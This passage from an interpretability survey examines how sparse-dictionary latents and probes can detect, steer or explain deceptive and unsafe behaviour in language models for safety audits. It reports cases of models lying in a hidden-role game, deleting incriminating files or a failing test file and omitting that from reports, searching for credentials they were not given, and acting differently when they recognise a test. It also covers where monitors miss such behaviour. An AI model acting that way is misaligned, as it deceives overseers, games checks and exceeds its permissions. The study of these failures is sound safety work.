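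Gradient sensitivity only predicts a causal effect, so the 12% overlap is not the rate at which correlational and causal verdicts agree. Gradient sensitivity did no better here than probe alignment at finding latents that flip answers. Unlike the gradient attribution for ablation, neither ranking accounts for how strongly a latent fires.

For example, a latent with an alignment of 0.9 and an activation of 0.1 contributes 0.09 to the probe's score. One with an alignment of 0.3 and an activation of 5 contributes 1.5. Sorting by alignment ranks the first latent higher, although removing it changes the score very little.

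The most effective set came from a correlational method, which used neither gradients nor interventions on the model. The researchers trained a mask to reproduce the probe's score from as few latents as possible, which favours latents that are both aligned with the probe and active. Ablating the mask's top 16 latents flipped almost as many answers as removing the probe's whole direction, which flipped 18.1%. In this experiment, the failure came from matching latents by direction alone, and also using their activations largely fixed it.

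The advantage of the shared latents is also less secure than the headline result suggests. When the researchers chose latents on half of the statements and tested them on the other half, shared latents flipped 12.2% of answers and probe-only latents flipped 8.5%. The share of flipped answers also depended on the number of shared latents used. It peaked at 31% with 96, then fell to 10% with all 126, because the lower-ranked latents push the answer in the opposite direction.

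The flips also don't show that these latents carry truthfulness. In a test on 800 statements, the ablation changed 90 answers, 86 of them from "True" to "False", and accuracy fell from 40% to 33%. Tiwari and colleagues attribute this to the ablation removing evidence that the statement is true, but latents that simply promote the word "True" would produce the same pattern. Asking the model to answer "Correct" or "Wrong" instead, or to mark false statements with "True", would help distinguish the two explanations.

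### Interpretability and steering across dictionaries

In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025), Wang, Hu and colleagues trained 90 dictionaries on three language models and compared whole dictionaries instead of individual latents. They scored interpretability by how well automated descriptions of the latents predicted which new texts would activate them, and steering by AxBench's overall score.

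The rank correlation (Kendall's tau) between the dictionaries' interpretability and steering scores was 0.30, with a 95% interval from 0.16 to 0.42. Ignoring ties, this means that the more interpretable dictionary in a pair also steers better about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

The relationship depends on sparsity. The correlation was 0.54 among dictionaries with about 50 active latents per token and −0.22 among those with about 520, although with 15 dictionaries in each group, only the first figure is clearly different from zero. Among dictionaries of similar sparsity, the correlation averaged 0.17, and its interval included zero. Part of the 0.30 correlation may therefore reflect sparsity, which can affect both scores.

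A correlation between dictionaries doesn't show whether the better-described latents within a dictionary are the ones that steer. Here is an invented case with two latents in each:

| Dictionary | Latent | Interpretability | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| 1 | B | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| 2 | C | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| 2 | D | 1.0 | 0.3 |

Dictionary 2 has the higher average on both scores, but within each dictionary the more interpretable latent steers worse. The averages would therefore mislead an auditor choosing between latents in one dictionary.

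Wang and colleagues also selected the latents that most changed the model's confidence in its next token when amplified. This raised the average steering score on Gemma 2 2B from 0.133 to 0.328. They report that steering scores for these latents no longer correlated with interpretability (−0.07), and conclude that the gap between interpretability and usefulness is widest for the latents that steer best.

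That conclusion goes further than the measurement supports. The −0.07 is the correlation between a dictionary's interpretability and the percentage by which selecting latents improves its steering score. A dictionary that starts with a low score has more room for a large percentage improvement, so steering scores after selection could still rise with interpretability even if the percentage improvements don't.

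### Disagreements that better tests would not remove

Some latents would get different verdicts even if both tests were perfect. PolarBERT has the clearest examples. Removing the bright-clean latent barely affected the direction head. To check whether other latents were compensating, Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues removed all 194 latents that become more active as events get cleaner. In the main dictionary, this changed the direction error by only 0.02° but roughly doubled the error that the uncertainty head predicted.

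Two of the other three dictionaries also showed no meaningful effect on direction. In the third, the output changed by about 10° because the set included a latent that the whole representation depends on. Copying the clean latents' values into noisy events had no effect on direction either. The direction head reads only the 256 numbers under study, so the information couldn't have reached it by another route.

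A backup is therefore an unlikely explanation. The same latents pass only the correlational test for one head but pass both tests for the other, and these verdicts can all be right. So a model with several outputs may need a separate two-by-two table for each output.

The best direction for detecting a concept can also differ from the best direction for controlling it when no dictionary is involved. In *Gradients for Interventions and Activation Values for Detection*, Drechsel and Herbold (2026) built a direction for each concept from labelled pairs, such as the same sentence with "he" and with "she". Across 15 tasks and ten language models, directions from activations were best at detecting the concept, while directions from gradients were best at changing the model's behaviour, a difference that poor dictionary training can't explain.

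Timing may explain part of the difference. An activation reflects "she" only once the word is in the text, but an intervention has to act before the model produces the word. A latent could detect "she" perfectly and still fire too late to influence whether the model produces it. Drechsel and Herbold tested this by selecting dictionary latents from the position just before the word. For most models, detection got worse and intervention got better, though the latents still fell far short of the gradient directions.

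Intervention-only results can be correct for a similar reason. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) describes a latent in Gemma 2 9B that makes the model write words associated with reputation. The text that activates it has no simple description, because the latent fires where the next word is likely to concern reputation, and recognising such places requires predicting the text much as the model does.

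An auditor who labelled texts by whether they are about reputation would probably reject this latent. If the auditor instead labelled them by whether the next word concerns reputation, the latent might pass. The activation and causal tests would then agree without any change to the latent or the intervention, because the activation test would compare the latent with the model's output instead of its input.

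To check whether a match-only result is a mistake, the auditor can try a stronger intervention, such as ablating related latents together or patching them from a donor. If the original readout changes, the first test missed a real effect. If only a different readout changes, the model uses the latent for something else, and both verdicts can be correct. Guo and colleagues proved that natural activations and outputs alone don't determine what an intervention will do, so collecting more activations won't settle the question.

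## What each criterion implies for a safety audit

A safety auditor usually wants to make one of four claims about a latent, and each claim needs a different test. A false pass is accepting a wrong claim, and a false fail is rejecting a correct one.

| Claim | Test needed | Cost of a false pass | Cost of a false fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| "This latent warns us" | Catch rate and false-alarm rate on new, realistic text | Bad behaviour goes unnoticed | The auditor discards a working alarm |
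| "Suppressing it changes the behaviour" | Suppression where the behaviour occurs, with controls and a check for side effects | Developers rely on a fix that fails | Developers drop a fix that works |
| "This latent explains the behaviour" | Intervention within the latent's natural range, and a check that it fires first | Developers fix the wrong cause | Developers overlook the real cause |
| "The concept was not active" | A known miss rate | The auditor clears an unsafe model | The auditor investigates a harmless one |

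### "This latent warns us"

A correlational test is enough to show that a latent can warn of lies, because the latent doesn't have to cause them. Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026), in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, asked a version of Gemma 2 2B about real things and invented ones, such as the capital of "Norlandia". One latent fired on 88% of the invented names and none of the real ones. Amplifying it by up to 50 times didn't make the model refuse more often, so the latent fails a causal test for refusal, but it would still be useful for flagging questions about things that don't exist.

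If something never happens in n independent trials, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, with 95% confidence. Galeone and colleagues found no false alarms on 50 questions about real things, so the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 6%.

A latent's false-alarm rate matters because dangerous behaviour is rare. Suppose 100 of a million transcripts contain a lie, and a latent flags 90% of those and 1% of the honest ones. It flags 90 transcripts with lies and 9,999 without, so fewer than 1% of the flagged transcripts contain a lie. The latent is useful as an alarm only if someone can check about 10,000 transcripts.

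Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes one way to do the checking. Researchers chose latents for concepts such as deception and unsafe behaviour, then sampled transcripts from training. They flagged a transcript if a latent's highest activation was above the 99th percentile of a reference set. Claude sorted the flagged transcripts into groups and discarded groups where, for example, the text merely mentioned the concept. People then read the most worrying of the rest.

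In one flagged transcript, a "strategic manipulation" latent fired while the model searched the file system for information about how its task would be scored. The researchers didn't need to steer the latent, because the transcript shows what the model did. But to estimate how many problems the latents miss, auditors must also read a random sample of unflagged transcripts.

A latent's label doesn't establish that the latent will fire when the labeled behavior occurs. In *The Secret Agenda*, DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) had language models play a hidden-role game in which the model secretly leads one team and the other players demand to know its side. All 38 models they tested lied at least once. In Gemma 2, latents with labels such as "deception and betrayal" and "deception and manipulation" did not fire during most of the lies. Only one of the expected latents, for secrecy in interactions,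 fired reliably.

In a second experiment, DeLeeuw and colleagues gave Llama models 149 prompts designed to elicit insider trading. Average latent activations differed depending on whether the model traded or refused. However, the latents that differed most had labels such as "Financial trading transactions" and "Quantity fields in structured data", so they may detect trades rather than dishonesty. The paper also presents this evidence as plots, without the error rates an auditor needs.

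An alarm can also fail on a new kind of text. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, trained deception probes on Llama 3.1 8B. Three of their five probes separated honest from deceptive examples perfectly on held-out data of the same kind. On two other datasets, the best AUROCs were 0.992 and 0.706. In the first, as in the training data, the honest and deceptive answers have identical wording and only the context differs. An auditor who tested only on that kind of data would greatly overestimate the alarm's accuracy elsewhere.

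### "Suppressing it changes the behaviour"

DeLeeuw and colleagues tested whether suppressing latents would stop Llama 3.3 70B from lying in a version of the game with teams called Snails and Slugs. They searched a dictionary for latents with labels related to deception and tuned more than 100 of them on a scale from −1 to +1. The model, secretly the Slugs' leader, kept claiming to be a Snail. By contrast, tuning a latent for bananas stopped the model from mentioning bananas.

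At least four explanations are possible.

| Explanation | Evidence in the study | Experiment that would help decide |
|---|---|---|
| The labels are wrong | Latents with similar labels were silent during lies in Gemma 2 | Choose latents by comparing lies with honest answers in the same game |
| Other latents do the same job | None directly | Suppress growing groups of latents together |
| The doses were too weak | The banana latent responded, and tuning some identity latents made the text incoherent | Try several doses of each latent |
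| The lie doesn't use the concept of deception | A false claim is an ordinary move in a hidden-role game | Repeat the test on lies outside games |

Weak doses seem least likely to be the general explanation, because the same tool had strong effects on other latents. Wrong labels have the most support, although that evidence comes from a different model. A label based on the text that activates a latent may describe text about deception. Such text needn't activate the same latents as telling a lie. The study can't rule out the other two explanations, and DeLeeuw and colleagues call these observations preliminary.

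Lim, Leow and Chia (July 2026), in *Transcoders for Investigating Deception in Language Models*, chose deception latents by their effects instead of their labels. The latents came from transcoders, sparse dictionaries that learn to reproduce a layer's output from its input. They gave Qwen3-4B a random string, told it to keep the string hidden, and had a user ask for it. They traced influences from words such as "hidden" to the answer, steered the latents along those paths, and kept 112 that could switch the model between withholding and revealing the string.

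They then steered the ten most common of these latents together. Suppression meant subtracting five times each latent's activation, leaving it at −4 times its natural value. The model then revealed the string in every case where it had previously withheld it. Boosting the latents made the model withhold the string in 21% of the cases where it had revealed it, but also reveal it in 50% of the cases where it had withheld it.

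Any answer without the string counted as deceptive, even nonsense, so incoherent answers may have inflated the 21%. They can't explain the suppression result, because answers counted toward it only if they contained the string. But the model also revealed the string half the time when the latents were boosted, so part of the suppression effect may come from disturbing the model rather than removing the concept of secrecy. Lim and colleagues tested only one steering strength.

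The control groups came from the other 102 latents, all of which had already changed an answer. The comparison therefore shows that the top ten have more effect than other effective latents, but not how they compare with ordinary ones. The top ten also had an advantage because they appeared most often, and multiplying a latent's activation does nothing on prompts where the latent is inactive.

The two studies don't directly contradict each other, because Lim and colleagues count obeying an instruction to keep a secret as deception, which is quite different from lying to win a game. Their result makes it worth choosing latents by their effect in the Snails and Slugs game, but doesn't show that doing so would stop the lies.

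In 2025, OpenAI researchers studied emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as incorrect advice, makes it behave badly in unrelated conversations. They selected latents by how much their activations changed during this training, and also steered them. Steering the original model toward a "toxic persona" latent made it misbehave, and steering the misaligned model away from that latent made it behave better. Together, these effects are much stronger evidence that the latent carries the concept than its label is.

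As Drechsel and Herbold found for other concepts, the best detector may not be the best intervention. In Bajwa and Poesio's experiments, logistic regression gave the best detectors of deception and of high-stakes situations on new data, while differences between class averages gave the best steering directions. For sycophancy, however, a difference between averages detected best, and a probe with learned weights for each token steered best. Bajwa and Poesio suggest that the sycophancy result partly reflects the data, because sycophantic and honest replies differed mainly in their last few words.

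Steering was measured by the model's own answer when asked whether a transcript showed the behaviour, and by a second model's rating, from 1 to 10, of how strongly newly written replies showed it. Steering towards "high stakes" on real conversations moved the model's own answer by 1.34 times the normal gap between low-stakes and high-stakes transcripts, but raised the second model's rating only from 1.67 to 2.38. Steering changed how the model classified a conversation but hardly changed what it wrote, so an auditor who asks the model about its behaviour may overestimate the effect of an intervention.

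Galeone and colleagues found a similar split. From layer 5 onwards, a probe separated real from invented names perfectly, but steering with the difference between the two groups' average activations made the model refuse less often and invent more answers. They also built two directions from the model's output vocabulary, one for detecting invented names and one for producing refusals, and found a cosine similarity of only 0.12 between them.

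Galeone and colleagues found that this similarity doesn't predict which behaviours an auditor can steer. Llama 3.2 1B had a similarity of 0.20 and refused every question about invented things without any steering. Many different directions can detect the same property, so there is no single angle between detection and control.

### Suppressing awareness of a test

An auditor can also suppress a latent to test whether it prevents bad behaviour. Claude Sonnet 4.5 took no misaligned actions on 100 honeypot prompts, which tempt a model to misbehave, for example by deleting evidence against itself. However, it mentioned in more than 80% of its replies that it might be in a test, so it might have behaved well only because it recognised the test.

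Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for that model describes an experiment on this. Researchers chose ten latents related to fiction, fakery and testing. Four of them had become more active on misalignment tests during training, including one for "fake or suspicious content". The researchers also used four directions from pairs of prompts, such as one describing a test and one describing an ordinary conversation. They then steered the model away from each of the fourteen directions at every token.

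| Test | Replies mentioning a test, before steering | Misaligned actions, before steering | Misaligned actions, after steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots (100 prompts) | Over 80% | 0% | Up to 8–9% |
| Research sabotage (50 prompts) | 100% | 0% | Up to a few percent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

On the honeypots, most directions gave rates of 1–5% or zero. Steering away from ten random latents at the same strength produced no misaligned actions, which is good evidence that the result isn't due to general damage to the model. These controls are a fair comparison for the ten chosen latents but not necessarily for the four prompt-pair directions, whose strengths varied. The highest rate is also the best of fourteen attempts, at strengths the researchers tuned to make effects visible.

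The result supports the claim that suppressing some of these directions makes misaligned actions more likely on some tests. It is less clear that recognising a test prevents those actions. Anthropic acknowledges that a direction might combine awareness of a test with ethical behaviour, though the latents' labels make this less likely. In one example, the steered model deleted incriminating files without its usual reasoning about the decision, so the steering may have impaired its reasoning.

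Even with this uncertainty, an auditor learns more from the experiment than from the original score of zero. Some of the model's good behaviour depends on directions that might be less active in real use. The highest rate after steering was still below the earlier Claude Sonnet 4's rate of roughly 11% without steering.

For Mythos Preview, Anthropic repeated the experiment using three directions from pairs of prompts instead of dictionary latents. The controls came from unrelated pairs, such as a train arriving at a station and a train leaving it. Suppressing awareness of testing mainly made the model more willing to help with misuse and had limited effects on power-seeking and self-preservation.

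Another Mythos Preview experiment shows why a single success rate can mislead. In one transcript, the model searched for login credentials that nobody had given it. Steering with an "unsafe and risky code" latent in either direction reduced this behaviour. Pushing the latent down made the model do the task by ordinary means, while pushing it up made the model refuse the task as unsafe. An auditor who counted only credential searches would miss this difference. In other settings, a moderate upward push made the misaligned action more common, and a stronger one led to refusals.

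### "This latent explains the behaviour"

A latent can correctly flag a problem and still be unrelated to its cause. In one example from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, the model called a tool that was supposed to return 491 but returned 492, then reported that the tool had returned 491. Latents for deception activated, so researchers investigated whether the model had meant to deceive the user.

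An attribution graph, which maps estimated influences between latents, showed where the answer came from. The model had already computed 491 while reading the problem, and an "ends in 91" latent from that calculation outweighed an "ends in 92" latent from the tool's result. The deception latents fired on tokens after the false report, so they could not have caused it, although they correctly flagged it.

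An explanation based on the deception latents might have led developers to train against an intention to deceive, when the problem was that an earlier calculation overrode the tool. Checking which came first takes little effort and would have ruled out that explanation. The graph only estimates influences, so ablating the "ends in 91" latent would be a direct test of the better explanation, that the earlier calculation was responsible.

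A latent may fire before a behaviour, or strongly affect it when researchers force the latent to an unnatural value, without normally causing it. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic therefore also tested whether natural changes in four of the model's awareness latents went with changes in behaviour. Researchers sampled ten replies to each of 100 honeypot prompts from an earlier version of the model that still sometimes misbehaved. Among replies that didn't mention a test, the latents distinguished aligned from misaligned ones better than chance, but only weakly.

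Anthropic concludes that the rise in the "fake or suspicious content" latent during training is probably part of the reason misaligned behaviour fell. This is plausible, but lowering the latent to its earlier, natural level would be a better test than pushing it in the opposite direction. If misaligned behaviour returned at that level, the rise would explain at least part of the improvement.

Anthropic had stronger evidence about destructive actions by Mythos Preview, such as deleting files without permission, though it concerns directions for emotions and personality traits rather than dictionary latents. Researchers cut real transcripts just before the destructive action and let the model continue. Steering towards calm, positive emotions made destructive actions more common, while steering towards caution or frustration made them less common and led the model to deliberate more. These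 results agree with the pattern in unsteered transcripts, where directions for positive emotions were more active and those for caution less active before destructive actions than before harmless ones.

Awareness of wrongdoing is weaker evidence. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of one model, reports that the model sometimes takes reckless actions while its activations indicate awareness that they are transgressive. These activations could help a monitor catch such actions, but they don't explain why the model takes them. The card also reports that steering against grader awareness, the model's internal representation of being graded, changed how Mythos 5 communicates in coding tasks. This result shows that grader awareness affects communication, but not that it causes the reckless actions.

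### "The concept was not active"

Silence is informative only if the latent usually fires when the concept is active. Let p be the chance that the concept was active before anyone checked, m the latent's miss rate and f its false-alarm rate. After the latent stays silent, the chance is

pm / (pm + (1 − p)(1 − f))

Suppose the concept is present in 20% of cases (p) and the latent fires in 5% of the cases where it is absent (f). If the latent misses 10% of the cases where the concept is present, then seeing it not fire lowers the chance that the concept is present from 20% to 2.6%. If it misses 80% of them, the chance falls only to 17%. In the hidden-role game, deception latents that did not fire during most lies would provide little more reassurance than in this second case.

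The dictionary may also have no latent for the concept. During training, Mythos Preview had to make five failing tests pass without modifying any test files. Its solution broke another test, so it deleted that test's file and didn't mention the deletion in its report. Anthropic examined the activations with a verbaliser, a version of the model trained to describe activations in words. On about 10% of tokens, the descriptions mentioned a possible grader, although the model's text never did. Researchers found no dictionary latent for grader awareness and suspect that the dictionary was too small to learn one.

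The verbaliser's descriptions can include false details, and they may partly reflect the prompt, since the instructions for this task mentioned a reward. Even so, the lack of an active latent didn't show that the model wasn't representing a grader. An auditor can check for this problem with prompts that openly discuss grading. If no latent fires on those, the dictionary can't show that the concept is absent on other prompts.

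The same caution applies when the verbaliser finds nothing. In automated safety tests of Mythos Preview, 83.0% of the model's turns showed no sign of evaluation awareness in either the activations or the text, 7.6% showed some and 9.4% were ambiguous. A separate probe for evaluation awareness agreed only weakly with the verbaliser, so at least one of the two must be inaccurate. These methods may have missed some cases, so the true share of turns without awareness could be lower than 83.0%.

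Measuring a miss rate requires cases where the concept is definitely active. These are fairly easy to find for French text but hard to find for an intention to deceive, because researchers can't observe the intention directly. They can measure misses on known false statements, but that miss rate doesn't cover every kind of deception. Even if a latent fires on all 60 known lies in a test, its miss rate on similar lies could still be as high as 5%.

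### Behaviour that never appears in testing

Ablation is harder to use for dangerous concepts than for French text because the model may never show the dangerous behavior during an audit. If a model never sabotages its work during the audit, its sabotage rate is zero before and after ablation, whether the latent would cause sabotage in other circumstances or has nothing to do with it. If the latent responds only to a rare trigger that the tests don't include, it will also be inactive in every test, so there is nothing to ablate.

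Steering tests sufficiency, so it doesn't establish whether suppression would work in real use. Bajwa and Poesio steered only examples that already lacked the target behaviour, so steering away from it had no consistent effect. They note that suppression needs its own test.

When a behaviour is rare, researchers have several partial solutions. An earlier version of the model may still misbehave, as an earlier version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 did, but later training may have changed how the latents work. Starting from real transcripts cut off just before a harmful act, as Anthropic did for Mythos Preview, can make the behaviour common enough to study. Researchers can easily instruct a model to keep a secret, but a latent that controls that secrecy may not control spontaneous deception.

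A more sensitive readout can also help. Even if a model never deletes a file, ablating the latent can lower the probability of the delete command from, say, 2% to 0.1%. Measuring that probability tests whether the latent contributes to it on the audit's prompts, but it can't test a latent that is inactive on all of them.

When the behaviour never appears, the auditor can still put an upper limit on how common it is. With none in 100 prompts, the true rate could be as high as 3%, or 30,000 cases in a million similar uses. This limit applies only if the model behaves the same way in the audit as in real use. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5's internal representations seem to largely distinguish evaluations from real use, although this has so far had only modest effects on its behaviour. If those effects grow, running more tests of the same kind won't make the limit reliable.

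### A reporting form for one concept

An auditor can report the evidence for a concept on a single form, with a separate verdict for each claim. In this invented example, the concept is "hiding a failed test from the user" and the model is a coding assistant. The auditor set a minimum effect of 10 percentage points before running the interventions.

| Entry | Result |
|---|---|
| Latent | Number 4,118 of 65,536, at layer 20 |
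| How the auditor chose it | Highest AUROC on 400 replies, none of them reused below |
| Catch rate | Fires on 164 of 200 new replies that hide a failure (82%; 95% interval 76% to 87%) |
| False-alarm rate | Fires on 6 of 600 new honest replies (1%; 95% interval 0.5% to 2.2%) |
| Behaviour before intervention | The model hides a failure on 60 of 300 test prompts (20%) |
| Timing | Fires before the misleading sentence in 45 of those 60 replies |
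| Ablation of this latent | Rate falls from 20% to 14%; the largest fall among 99 matched controls is 3 points |
| Ablation with four related latents | Rate falls from 20% to 5%; the largest fall among 99 matched groups is 4 points |
| Side effects of the group ablation | Coding tasks solved: 71% before, 70% after; coherent replies: 99% before, 98% after |
| Behaviour that never appeared | Hiding a security flaw: none in 300 prompts, so the true rate could be as high as 1%; suppression untested |
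| "This latent warns us" | Supported for similar replies, with about 18% of cases missed |
| "Suppressing it changes the behaviour" | Not supported for this latent alone, because 6 points is below the minimum; supported for the group of five |
| "This latent explains the behaviour" | Partly supported: it usually fires first and contributes, but most of the effect needs the other four latents |
| "The concept was not active" | Not supported by silence alone, which lowers the chance from 20% to about 4% |
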